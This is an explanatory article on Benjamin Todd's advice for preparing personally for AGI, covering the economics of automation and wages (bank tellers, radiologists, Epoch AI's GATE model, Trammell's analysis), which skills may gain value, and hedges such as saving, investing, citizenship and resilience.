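# Benjamin Todd's advice to build skills that complement AI and to hedge against AGI

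## What Todd advises and the economics behind it

Benjamin Todd is a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. Since late 2024 he has also advised people on how to prepare personally for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work about as well as people or better. He advises them to learn skills that gain value as AI improves, and to move to new ones as AI takes over more tasks. He also recommends hedges, which are steps that would help in the outcome that would otherwise hurt them most. For example, he suggests saving more money because wages might eventually collapse.

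Todd published his advice on hedging first, in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, which he posted on Substack on 22 December 2024. He recommended savings, certain investments, citizenship of a country likely to control AGI's wealth, and a safe place to live. His advice on skills followed in *How not to lose your job to AI*, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2025. That August he discussed both topics in a Future of Life Institute interview, *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. His book *80,000 Hours* came out in May 2026, and the charity has put the book's chapter on skills online as *How to get good at something useful*. In the week of the book's release, he restated the economics on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi.

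All these texts rest on the economic claim that automation lowers the value of the skills it replaces and raises the value of those it doesn't replace, so average wages can rise for years even if they eventually fall.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a consultant sells a report for $800. The report takes four hours of drafting and four hours of discussion with the client, so the consultant earns $100 an hour. Now suppose AI can do the drafting for almost nothing.

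AI is a substitute for drafting. It replaces the skill, which loses value as AI gets better or cheaper, and nobody will now pay $100 for an hour of drafting. Discussion is a complement, a skill that becomes more valuable as AI gets better or cheaper. It is also the bottleneck, the step that limits total output once the other steps have become cheap. If a report still sells for $800, the consultant earns that in four hours, so an hour of discussion brings in $200.

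Competition from consultants with the same AI could halve the price of a report to $400. The consultant would then be back at $100 an hour, and if clients wanted no more reports than before, there would be only half as much work. The total amount of work therefore depends on how many more reports clients buy at the lower price. Demand is elastic when it grows more than in proportion to the fall in price, which here means that halving the price more than doubles the number of reports sold. If clients buy three times as many, consultants work 50% more hours in total than they did before AI.

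Todd illustrates the difference with accounts and holidays. He told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most people file accounts once a year and would keep the savings if AI did the job for a tenth of the cost. If luxury holidays fell to a tenth of their price, many people would take a lot more of them. He applies the same reasoning to hiring. A marketer who costs $50,000 and brings in $30,000 is not worth employing, but if AI raises that revenue to $60,000, a firm that previously had no such job creates one.

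Now suppose AI can also hold the discussion, just as well, for $20 an hour. Clients would then not need to pay a person more than that, even one as skilled as the consultant, because AI could do the last task that had required the consultant's expertise. Todd derives four tests for a skill from this mix of scarcity, demand and substitution: whether it is hard for AI, whether it is needed to deploy AI, whether people want much more of what it produces, and whether it is hard for others to learn.

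### Bank tellers, textiles and radiologists

Todd's main historical example is the bank teller. Cash machines spread through American banks in the mid-1990s. As Todd recounts in the 80,000 Hours article, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became much cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. Total teller employment kept rising for about two decades, though many people had expected the machines to put tellers out of work. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Their employment peaked in 2008 and has since declined, which Todd attributes to online banking, because customers no longer needed the branch.

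For elastic demand to preserve teller jobs, it had to produce about 62% more branches, because each branch employed 13 tellers instead of 21. The economist James Bessen, who made the case famous in the book *Learning by Doing* (2015), attributed the new branches to the lower cost of running one. But in 1994 Congress also gave banks much more freedom to open branches across state lines, so some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines. The timing of the decline is also hard to interpret, since 2008 was the year of the financial crisis. The case shows that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task, but it is weaker evidence that cash machines caused the hiring.

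Bessen's later paper, *Automation and jobs* (2019), provides broader evidence. The notes to the 80,000 Hours chapter draw on it for American cotton textiles, where output per worker grew by about 3% a year from 1820 to 1900. Employment rose from tens of thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands because so many more people bought cloth once it was cheaper. By 2011 it had fallen to 16,000. Steel followed a similar course, with more than 500,000 workers in the mid-twentieth century and about 100,000 in 2011. Employment fell partly because people eventually had as much cheap cloth and steel as they wanted, so further price cuts no longer attracted enough buyers to keep everyone employed. A job can therefore decline once demand stops being elastic, even if machines never take over all its tasks, and a worker who watches only what AI can do would miss that.

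Radiology is the case closest to present-day AI. Forecasters have long expected image recognition to make radiologists redundant, yet American employment rose from 29,530 in May 2021 to 31,960 in May 2023, according to the official statistics that the 80,000 Hours chapter cites. Todd attributes this to radiologists spending only about a third of their time on images. They spend the rest on work such as talking to patients, conferring with colleagues and deciding whether a scan can be trusted. If AI halves the time spent on images, a job that took six hours takes five, and output per radiologist rises by 20%. Even if AI read every image instantly, the remaining work would be a bottleneck. The same job would still take four hours, so output could rise by no more than 50%.

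A little evidence supports the one-third figure. A 2013 study that followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, but it did not measure how much of their work AI could take over. Some of their other tasks, such as deciding which scan a patient should have, also look open to automation. The employment figures show that AI had not displaced radiologists by 2023, which is compatible with Todd's explanation but also with hospitals having barely adopted the tools.

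### The GATE model and the last 1% of tasks

Tellers could move to other jobs. Todd's larger question is what happens if human employment as a whole rises and then falls as teller employment did, leaving no other jobs to move to. Here he relies on *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

In GATE, spending on chips and research produces more computing power, computing power lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more chips. Production follows the equation

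Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where Y is output, A is technology other than AI (which stays fixed), K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. The exponents α and μ set how much K and F matter. T is the total contribution of labour, and it combines a continuous range of tasks:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so a large amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Only people do the tasks that AI cannot yet do. In every task that AI can do, "digital workers" are perfect substitutes for human workers and add to their number.

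A toy economy shows why this produces a boom and then a crash. Suppose output requires equal amounts of 100 tasks, and 100 people do one task each, producing one unit of output in total. AI then takes over 50 tasks at negligible cost. The people move to the other 50, two to a task, and output doubles. When AI has taken 99 tasks, all 100 people work on the last one and output reaches 100 units. An additional worker now adds a whole unit, compared with a hundredth of a unit at the start. Then AI takes the last task. A person is now one worker among millions of digital ones, and adds a hundredth of a unit again. In GATE the fall can go further, because digital workers can multiply faster than buildings and machines, which leaves less equipment for each worker, human or digital.

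Todd describes a model run in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and 100% in the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037 and then crash towards zero. They keep rising for a while after AI can do everything because building enough computing power to deploy it takes time. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages don't crash. The 80,000 Hours chapter says wages in that case increase indefinitely, but its chart shows them rising fast and then levelling off at a high level. The equations imply that wages level off, because once automation stops at 99% and other technology stands still, nothing can push output per person much higher.

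Todd explains the contrast between 99% and 100% automation by comparing it to farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of people in rich countries, where incomes are around 100 times higher. The tasks that machines could not do expanded to fill the economy. His examples for the future are jobs that people want a human to do and the work of instructing and checking AI systems. He told Qureshi that he did not know whether partial or full automation was more likely.

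All of this describes a scenario, and Epoch AI states in the model's documentation that the outputs are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts". It recommends using the model for broad patterns rather than specific numbers, some of which are hard to believe. With the default settings, 20% of world output immediately goes to AI development, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic, and the podcast review *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out a default projection of 23% world growth in 2027. Epoch AI also assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing power, and that AI can replace physical labour without anyone building robots.

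The technical paper on *GATE* states that the current version of the model cannot model wages. Todd's wage chart instead plots the marginal product of labour, the output that one additional worker adds, which equals the wage only under full competition. In the model's default setting, workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks instantly and at no cost. In the alternative setting, displaced workers cannot move and leave the labour force permanently. Real workers fall somewhere in between, and the paper acknowledges that studies of past shocks typically find substantial obstacles to moving between occupations and regions. A tenfold rise in the average therefore doesn't guarantee a gain for someone whose tasks are automated early, which is why Todd tells people to move to other work.

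### Whether full automation must lower wages

GATE's crash is one possible result among several. The economist Philip Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that theory alone cannot settle whether wages would rise or fall. He takes full automation to mean that AI and robots can produce everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than human labour now does. In almost every economic model, output then rises greatly and the share of it that goes to wages shrinks greatly. Total wages are output multiplied by that share. If output grows twentyfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, total wages double. If the share falls to 0.6%, they drop by four-fifths.

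Which effect wins depends partly on how closely machines can replace people, and partly on returns to scale, that is, whether doubling all the labour and capital in the world would yield less than double the output, exactly double, or more. Trammell works through the combinations:

| Returns to scale | Machines can replace people but still complement them a little | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
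|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell argues that wages would not automatically fall across a whole economy if a robot could do a person's work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, though many people expect that no one would then hire them at a decent wage. Wages can fall this way in a single industry, where adding many robots drives down the price of the product. But in a whole economy with constant returns, adding robots is like adding people, and a larger population with proportionally more equipment is no poorer per person. The electricity becomes expensive instead, because it can now produce so much. In this simple setting, robots lower wages only if they crowd people out of something that cannot grow along with them, such as land or natural resources.

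Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too far from today's. An economy with hundreds of robots per person would be very different, and an Epoch AI essay argues that scarce inputs could then push wages below what a person needs to survive, though new technology might offset this. Trammell adds that wages can fall even under constant returns. If production by robots alone improves faster than the tools people work with, investors shift their capital to the robots, and people end up with less equipment each. Workers whose skills still complement machines can gain while others do not.

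Todd links to Trammell's essay and treats falling wages as a possibility to take seriously, not as a prediction. He argues in the 80,000 Hours article that, whether or not full automation is coming, people should now learn the skills that AI looks set to make more valuable over the next few years. Any full automation would follow a period of partial automation, during which the skills AI lacks should bring more pay and influence. This reasoning is sound as long as that period lasts long enough to make the learning worthwhile, which depends on how fast AI reaches the remaining tasks. It applies less well to money, because someone who expects wages to crash has more reason to save than someone who expects them to stay high. Todd adds a brief argument for saving at the same point in the article.

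## Which skills Todd expects to gain value

In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd gives each of his four tests for a skill its name in economics:

- The skill is hard for AI (low substitution).
- Deploying AI requires it (complementarity).
- It produces things that people want much more of (elastic demand).
- It is hard for other people to learn (inelastic labour supply, meaning that few new workers appear even when pay rises).

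Complementing AI is the second of Todd's four tests for a skill, so it is only part of what he recommends. He looks for skills that pass at least two of the tests and ideally all four.

### Why some work is hard for AI

Todd expects AI to remain unable to do some work, first because it lacks training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, mostly from the internet. They are good at recalling and recombining what people have written, which covers much of therapy, medical diagnosis and coding. But the internet contains no comparable record of physical movement. Realistic simulations are hard to build, so developers have to build real robots and collect data as they move around, which is expensive. Companies can easily collect more data on office work because computers can log every step. Todd expects AI to take longest to master physical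 tasks that require complex movement and high reliability in unpredictable surroundings. In the 80,000 Hours chapter, he describes driving as close to solved, and surgery and plumbing as much further off.

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make high scores more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It works much less well for building a company, because nobody knows for years whether the founder's decisions were right. Todd calls such tasks messy, because they lack clear instructions and measures of success, and long-horizon, because their results take so long to appear.

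Todd's examples of what AI could not yet do in June 2025 included getting a set of shelves installed in an office, which involves planning, hiring someone and checking the work. His best guess was that AI would find messy, long-horizon work hardest. But he said AI might overtake most people even at this work "relatively soon", and that it might also be decades away from doing the messiest tasks.

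Even where AI can do a task, people may want a human involved. The law may require someone to be liable, as with chartered engineers. Customers may want an expert to catch AI's strange mistakes, parents may prefer a human nanny, and doctors and lawyers may lobby for rules that protect their work. Todd is unsure how much protection this offers. He writes that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, but most play a recording because it is much cheaper. People also give up more by insisting on a human as AI improves. If an AI judge could decide cases instantly, almost for free and more accurately than a human, society might not accept the expense and delay of human judges.

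The final barrier is the supply of robots. In 2025 Todd put robot production in the millions and the number needed to automate all manual jobs at about a billion, so even a sudden breakthrough would take time to reach most workers. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, an interview of July 2026, he said the wait could shrink if car factories switched to making robots, as they switched to aircraft in the Second World War. He estimated that the world's car factories could then make something like a billion robots a year. The estimate assumes that they could produce the same weight of robots as of cars, and Todd called it very rough because robots are much more complex.

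### Complementarity, demand and competition from other workers

A skill can complement AI even if AI may eventually learn it. In Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* (2026), an interviewer asked Todd why AI was less likely to replace people who manage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He replied that he had chosen the skill because it complements AI, not because AI would be unable to do it.

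Managing agents includes deciding which problems to work on, writing clear specifications, understanding what users want, and designing checks for errors. Todd adds research taste, the ability to judge which scientific questions are worth pursuing. Choosing the right problems matters more as AI becomes able to generate more solutions. Complementary work also includes building what AI needs to spread, such as chips, data centres, power plants and secure computer systems. If AI becomes ten times as valuable, making it 1% better is worth ten times as much. Todd warns, however, that working on AI development increases the risks from AI.

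Tax filing fails the demand test, because a household needs it only once a year. Demand can also be fixed where a government sets it, as with Todd's example of nurses in Britain's National Health Service, who could become more efficient without any rise in pay or numbers. He expects people to want much more healthcare in general, along with better housing, entertainment and research. Demand for luxuries could grow especially fast if AI concentrates wealth among the owners of capital, and he suggests personalised tea tastings in San Francisco as a business that might benefit.

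Ride-sharing apps show that growing demand does not guarantee higher pay. Taxis became cheaper and more convenient, and people took many more rides. But the apps also made it easier to become a driver. In London, for example, drivers no longer had to memorise the street map. According to the 80,000 Hours chapter, the number of drivers tripled while their wages fell by about 20%. Todd therefore favours skills that take other people a long time to learn.

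### Five workers compared

Todd does not score his examples, but his reasoning implies roughly the following:

| Worker | Hard for AI | Needed for deploying AI | People would buy far more | Hard for others to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailor of bespoke suits | Yes | No | Perhaps, as a luxury | Yes |
| Preparer of routine tax returns | No | No | No | Partly |
| Waiter at an expensive restaurant | Yes | No | Yes | No |
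| Data-centre electrician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who reviews AI agents' code | For now | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tailor comes from a long line of tailors and makes Neapolitan suits, a skill that AI cannot easily copy. But better AI does not increase the need for suits, so Todd expects the skill's value to rise only about as fast as incomes in general. He expects the same for the waiter. Richer people eat out more and may want a human to serve them, but many other workers could take the job at short notice.

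A construction worker who trains as an electrician and specialises in data centres is harder to replace. Electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average, according to the 80,000 Hours chapter. That figure fits Todd's argument but is weak evidence for it. It compares pay between places rather than over time, and electricians might earn more in northern Virginia anyway because it is an expensive area near Washington.

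Todd's most recent example is the software engineer. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that every software engineer had in effect become the manager of ten AI agents, and that engineers reported being busier than before. The agents write code faster than people can check it, so code review has become the bottleneck and a more valuable skill. It would lose that added value if AI could also check code reliably.

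These cases suggest that passing two tests is a minimum. The tailor and the waiter both pass two, yet Todd expects them only to keep pace with the economy. He expects the electrician and the engineer to do better, and their skills are also needed to deploy AI. If AI does a skill well, passing other tests cannot make up for that. Medical diagnosis takes years to learn and belongs to a field with growing demand, but Todd still lists recalling medical knowledge among the skills that AI may devalue.

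### Six groups of skills

Todd uses the tests to identify six broad groups of skills. His top practical recommendation is using AI to solve real problems, which means knowing where AI systems are weak, giving them clear instructions, and combining them into a process that works. Anyone can start by using the newest models to get something done in their current job or a side project. People who want to learn faster could join a growing startup that applies AI to a practical problem. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Todd predicted that managing teams of AI agents would be one of the most valuable skill sets of the next few years. He agreed with the host that most industries were still using AI far less than they could.

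Personal effectiveness means being organised and proactive, working well with others, and learning quickly. These skills are useful in almost any job, so they keep their value when people have to change jobs. Social skills may matter more as routine work disappears, because more of the remaining work will be coordinating with other people. Todd imagines three founders who run a large team of AI agents and constantly need to update one another. He suggests starting with better working habits and AI tutors, which offer cheap one-to-one teaching on almost any subject.

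Leadership covers management, entrepreneurship, strategy and expert judgement. Much of this work is messy and takes a long time to complete, and AI lets each leader achieve more. Beginners can practise on a small scale by managing a contractor or volunteers, or helping to launch a product. Todd is more cautious about deep expertise. The standard for it will keep rising as AI improves, so he recommends it only to people who can reach the front of their field fast enough and stay there.

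Todd expects communications and taste to gain value because AI makes text and images easy to produce, so choosing what is good and earning an audience's trust as a particular person matter more. He suggests building a relationship with a specific audience, for instance through a YouTube channel, and relying more on personality and storytelling than on information people could get from a chatbot.

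Getting things done in government means knowing whom to talk to and how to present a policy so that it passes. Todd expects this skill to stay valuable because citizens want real people to make political decisions, and because governments adopt technology slowly and face little competition. He still expects many routine civil service jobs to shrink, so he suggests starting by working for someone who is already good at getting policies passed, for example on the staff of a member of Congress.

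Complex physical skills require precise work in unpredictable or high-stakes settings, such as wiring a data centre or maintaining semiconductor equipment. They benefit from the slow arrival of robots. The usual way to learn them is an apprenticeship, preferably in a growing field.

### Skills with an uncertain future

Todd describes the future value of four other kinds of skill as uncertain. He avoids saying they will lose value, because demand for them could rise first, as it did for bank tellers.

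Routine office work includes administration, translation, simple writing and standard analysis. Todd reports that almost all the research on the current wave of AI finds the largest effects in white-collar jobs paying about $100,000 to $200,000 a year in the United States. The economist Michael Webb, for example, compared the text of patents with descriptions of each job's tasks, because inventors usually patent a way to automate a task before employers adopt it. Such studies identify the tasks that technology could affect, but they do not show whether employers will then hire fewer people. Todd guesses that organisations will become top-heavy, with fewer junior staff and more managers overseeing AI agents. He is somewhat more optimistic about strategy consulting than accounting, because companies want advice on how to use AI and accountants do less novel strategic work.

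About ten years ago, 80,000 Hours advised people to learn to code, just before demand boomed. Todd now thinks a month or two spent learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, because AI tools speed up the learning and let beginners build more, but years of training may be worth less. He says similar things about mathematics and applied science, especially work that applies existing knowledge to well-defined questions.

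In visual creation, studios laid off large numbers of animators and special effects artists in 2024, though employment of graphic designers was flat. Predictable manual work includes driving and many warehouse jobs. Todd wrote in 2025 that mass layoffs of drivers within five years would not surprise him.

### Choosing jobs and training

Todd expects AI to make leadership skills more valuable but to reduce the value of the junior office jobs where people used to learn them. He therefore advises graduates to skip routine entry-level posts if they can. He favours small, growing organisations because they give new employees varied responsibilities early, whereas large companies tend to give beginners specialised, routine tasks. People who cannot find such a role can practise through a side business, a blog or a community project. Another option is work that depends on physical presence and social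 skills, such as organising events.

He is also wary of long training, such as a PhD or a medical degree, because the job market may change before the student finishes. He does not object to one or two years of training, and he thinks most students should finish college. He usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work. Graduate study can still make sense for someone who can do useful work while studying, has few alternatives or expects AI to progress slowly.

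Todd offered a rough calculation in The Cognitive Revolution interview. If a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, he said, they make up for the lost time in about four or five years, so the training is worthwhile even for someone planning only five years ahead. This is slightly optimistic, because a full year without output takes five more years to make up at 20% extra, or six years in total. Breaking even within five years, including the training year, would take a 25% gain. His conclusion still holds for training that raises productivity by more than that, or that people can combine with work. Medicine would require a much larger gain, because someone who trains for eight years and plans over ten has two working years left, and each would have to be worth five ordinary ones.

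Todd's 2026 advice puts more weight on what a skill is worth today. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said it made little sense to tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber. Plumbers' pay may grow faster, but it starts lower. If the consultant's pay started at $100,000 and fell 3% a year, while the plumber's started at $60,000 and rose 5% a year, the plumber would earn more per year from the eighth year. The plumber's total earnings would not overtake the consultant's until the fourteenth. Todd would rather such a student choose office work that involves social skills, management or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade has become stronger for someone already undecided between a trade and college.

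The comparison assumes that the student can get the consulting job and that its pay declines gradually. In the same conversation, Todd gave a reason to doubt that the decline would be gradual. He imagined AI that could do 0.5% of a job in the first year and improved eightfold each year, so it would do 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and practically everything in the fourth.

For this reason the 80,000 Hours chapter favours skills that are quick to learn relative to their value and easy to transfer between jobs. Management is an example, because nearly every organisation needs managers. When the host of SuperDataScience asked where people working in AI could find solid ground, Todd said that "there isn't really solid ground" and that they should keep moving into whatever had become the key bottleneck.

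Moving too early also has a downside, because a skill may be worth most shortly before AI masters it. Todd told the same host that machine learning engineers, who build and train AI systems, might not need to change track until the end, because by the time AI could do all their work, it might be close to doing everyone else's. Workers in other fields could have less time to react. In Todd's eightfold example, only a year passes between AI doing a third of a job and doing nearly all of it.

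## Hedging against AGI with savings, citizenship and resilience

Skills earn money through wages, so they cannot protect anyone from an economy-wide fall in wages. In a crash like the one in GATE, even the best electricians and managers would lose their pay. A 30-year-old with $20,000 in the bank is especially exposed, because nearly all their wealth is future pay. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Todd advised staying one step ahead of automation, earning well while that lasts, and saving enough to live on afterwards.

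Todd argues that people should plan for the scenarios in which their choices matter, unless they put something like 99% of the probability on scenarios in which they don't. He is responding to people who think hedging is pointless because AGI will bring either death or abundance, and savings help in neither case. He accepts that they may be right. His argument is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how much to give up, because people live with those sacrifices in every scenario they survive, including those where preparing doesn't help.

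### Saving more money

Todd says that spending 20% more each year for five years would add little to his well-being, perhaps an extra holiday, but that if he spent everything and AGI did not arrive, he would have no pension.

He also refers to a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, which can be used to work out how much of their wealth investors should spend each year. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that money stops mattering, through death or abundance. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wealth to spend each year then rises by

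h / γ

where γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. If h is 5% and γ is 3, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points. Someone who would otherwise have spent 4% of their wealth a year should spend 5.7%.

Todd said that even giving a lot of weight to the possibility of money becoming useless justifies spending only 1% or 2% more. The formula gives a similar figure if he meant percentage points of wealth. But raising annual spending from 4% to 5.7% of wealth means spending over 40% more each year, which is a bigger change than he implied, though still far from spending everything. The simplest version of the formula also leaves out wages, and the risk of losing them is another reason to save.

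Todd also expects AI to set off an enormous investment boom in chips, robots and factories. Capital would be scarce for a while, so returns would be high, and he suggests that savings could grow 100-fold or more. Savers could then buy things that no one can buy today, such as treatments that extend life. Todd thinks many people would want as many extra years of healthy life as they could afford. This argument for saving is weaker for people whose goals cost little.

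### Saving 10% or 30% of pay

Suppose two people each earn $60,000 a year after tax for five years, and then wages fall to zero. One has saved 10% and the other 30%, and both keep spending as before.

| | Saves 10% | Saves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $54,000 | $42,000 |
| Savings after five years | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| How long they last | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |
| How long they last if investments treble | 1.7 years | 6.4 years |

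The person who saves more has three times as much money and also needs less each year. Neither could retire on these sums. But if investments grew 100-fold, even the person who saves less would have $3 million, enough for more than 50 years. So for covering basic needs, a high savings rate matters most when returns are moderate.

If wages rise instead, the heavier saver still has the extra $60,000 but would have benefited more from spending it earlier. Suppose pay doubles to $120,000 and the lighter saver, still saving 10%, now spends $108,000 a year. Spread over 20 years, the extra savings would let the heavier saver spend $3,000 a year more than that, or less than 3%. To build up those savings, the heavier saver spent 22% less than the lighter one for five years, when both earned half as much.

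### Investments, land and fixed-rate debt

Shares that gain from an AI boom can hedge against lost wages because they should do well if AI replaces workers. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall, but the owner probably still has a job. The hedge fails if shares and wages fall together, for instance if an AI crash causes a recession and layoffs. People who work for AI companies and also hold their shares are especially exposed to this risk.

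Concentrating on a few companies adds further risks. The biggest winners may not exist yet or may not sell shares to the public, competition may pass the gains to customers, and governments may tax them away. Even investors who agree about AI can get very different results. Commenters on the investment discussion *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* compared a 12% return on one selection of AI shares in 2024 with 34% for a fund of American technology shares. One added that a higher return may only reflect greater risk. A broad fund reduces the danger of picking the wrong company but gains less if AI companies do best. Buying newly issued shares in an AI company also raises an ethical problem, because it helps pay for systems the buyer may consider dangerous.

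Land is another possible investment, because its supply is fixed. Todd expects the value of rural land to depend ultimately on how much sunlight it receives and whether robot factories could use it. He treats land in city centres as a luxury. People who no longer need to live near work might move out, but he thinks rich people would still want a home by the Seine in Paris.

An AI-generated abstract of Todd's December 2024 essay also lists long-term, fixed-rate debt among the steps that could pay off in a boom. The borrower keeps paying the old interest rate while returns on investments rise. Someone who borrows at 5% and earns 15% keeps the difference, and inflation would make the debt easier to repay.

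But borrowers must keep making payments if their wages stop. A 30-year mortgage of $300,000 at 5% costs about $19,300 a year. The heavier saver's $90,000 would cover that for less than five years, even if none of it went on other expenses. Borrowing to buy shares is riskier, because the shares can fall while the debt stays the same. If AI made prices fall generally, the real value of the debt would also rise. This hedge therefore suits people who have enough cash to keep paying through a long gap in income. It is also harder to arrange in Britain than in the United States, because most British mortgages fix the rate for only a few years.

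### Citizenship of a country with AI wealth

If wages disappear, most people will depend on what their government gives them. Todd therefore suggests becoming a citizen of a country likely to control much of the wealth from AI. His main example is the United States, and the abstract also mentions its close allies.

Todd expects a country like the United States to share some of this wealth. By his rough estimate, it already collects about 30% of national income in tax and spends much of that on welfare. If the economy grew tenfold and a tenth of it went to welfare, those payments would equal today's entire US output. He also expects enormous political pressure to tax AI companies if wages fall while a few owners become trillionaires. He thinks redistribution would fail mainly if an entrenched authoritarian government could ignore its people, and he agrees that a single company gaining overwhelming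 power would also be a serious problem.

The essayist L Rudolf L gives a further reason to move early in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. They would also have less reason to admit immigrants, because the main economic benefit of immigration is the work immigrants do. The result could resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

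Todd estimated that someone entering the United States on a work visa could apply for citizenship after five to seven years, or around 2030 for someone who moved in 2025. This is optimistic for many people, because the law normally requires five years of permanent residence first, and getting that status can take years. Todd himself is not moving. He said he was too lazy and the personal sacrifice would be too great, though he might regret staying.

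How much of its AI wealth a country shares also matters. Payments worth 5% of an economy that has grown 20-fold would equal all of today's output, while 30% of one that has doubled would equal 60% of today's output. A poorer country with generous welfare could still be the better choice if the richer one shared almost nothing.

### Contacts, a safe place and mental resilience

Todd also advises people to get to know someone who follows AI closely and takes its more extreme possibilities seriously. That person could explain how good a new model really is when the news is confusing. He draws on his experience of COVID-19, when moving to the countryside in time made the following year much more pleasant for him. He also knew of people who had protected their investments, and he wishes 80,000 Hours had published its pandemic advice a week earlier.

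More information can also mean more stress, so Todd suggests choosing about five good sources and reading them at set times. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he used the prediction site Metaculus to track the estimated chance of a nuclear attack on London. He would have considered leaving if it had risen sharply, so he did not need to read every headline.

Todd compares preparing for rapid AI progress to knowing that the first weeks of COVID-19 will begin in two years and never end. To cope, he recommends exercise, time with friends, healthy routines, a good therapist or coach, and periods offline. The abstract adds a supportive community. He also likes the idea of living in the countryside, where he would feel calmer and somewhat safer from a biological or nuclear threat. For some people these aims conflict, because moving away from a city can mean leaving friends, informed contacts and a well-paid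 job.

In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (2026), Ben Norman recommends Todd's essay and adds cheaper measures. He thinks preparation helps mainly in "messy middle" scenarios, such as a severe pandemic or cyberattacks on basic services. He suggests a reusable respirator, one or two weeks of food, water and medicine, better passwords, and an agreed way for relatives to check that an urgent request for money is real. He would spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on these steps. They would also help in an ordinary power cut or fraud attempt, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast about AGI.

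### Doing time-sensitive things first

Todd advises postponing what AI may soon do much better and first doing whatever would improve one's position before AGI. He applied this to his own work by writing about AI before returning to effective altruism, because the writing on AI was urgent if AGI was near, and if it wasn't, he would still have time for the other topic. The same rule favours starting an immigration application or taking a well-paid job now. People might also bring forward experiences they would regret missing if AGI went badly.

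In a more controversial example, Todd suggests that someone who is indifferent between starting a family now and in five years might wait, using the time to earn more or work on AI safety and see how things develop. He stresses that waiting would be a real sacrifice for many people. John-Clark Levin goes further in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), predicting that fertility medicine in the 2030s will make having children in one's forties roughly as routine as in one's thirties today. Anyone who waits for that reason is relying on medicine that does not yet exist, and may be unable to have children if the medicine arrives late.

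The extra urgency may be temporary. Todd expects growth in computing power and the AI research workforce to become hard to sustain between about 2028 and 2032. If AI has not begun to improve itself rapidly by then, he thinks that step will probably take much longer. People could then reconsider how much to save and which plans to postpone.

### Whether savings will matter after AGI

L Rudolf L makes a strong case that money will matter more once AI can replace workers. Today, money often fails to buy talent. Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. The best people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work just for money. With AI, a company could run as many copies of its best AI worker as it could buy chips for, so it could turn money into results much more easily.

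Most people would meanwhile lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work, since strikes wouldn't threaten anyone if machines did the job. L Rudolf L also doubts that governments would equalise wealth, because large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or pandemics. People who owned little when AI replaced them might then never catch up.

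He thinks basic incomes could prevent poverty, however, and his main worry is a static society in which most people have no power. He has since said he did not want readers to respond by accumulating capital at AI companies or trading firms. His argument shows why owning a large share of the world's capital could bring lasting power, but a few years of saving from an ordinary salary would not buy such a share.

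Levin takes the opposite view on saving for the distant future. He argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050, because they will be much richer anyway if AGI goes well and may be dead if it goes badly. He recommends taking the family trip to Italy now.

A commenter called Eli replied that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Levin answered that most goods would become cheap and that people would run out of time to enjoy them before they ran out of money. He also expected governments to limit what capital could buy, for example by restricting private ownership of great paintings. He argued that small savings would secure a lasting share of vast wealth only if society excluded billions of people who own nothing while still protecting small shareholders from billionaires.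 He thought this unlikely, so he doubted that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 would make a measurable difference to anyone's share of resources beyond the solar system.

Levin still endorses emergency savings, and he aims his advice to spend at young people saving for a retirement in a world like today's. Another commenter thought saving was especially important outside the United States, because countries without major AI companies to tax might pay much lower basic incomes.

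Todd sounded closer to Levin in May 2026. He told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if people avoid an AI catastrophe, society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and "your material needs will be taken care of". She objected that this assumed someone had dealt with inequality. He replied that ordinary people would be worse off than now only if inequality rose hugely and there was no redistribution at all. In an economy 100 times larger, their share of income would have to fall to less than a hundredth of its present level for them to be worse off.

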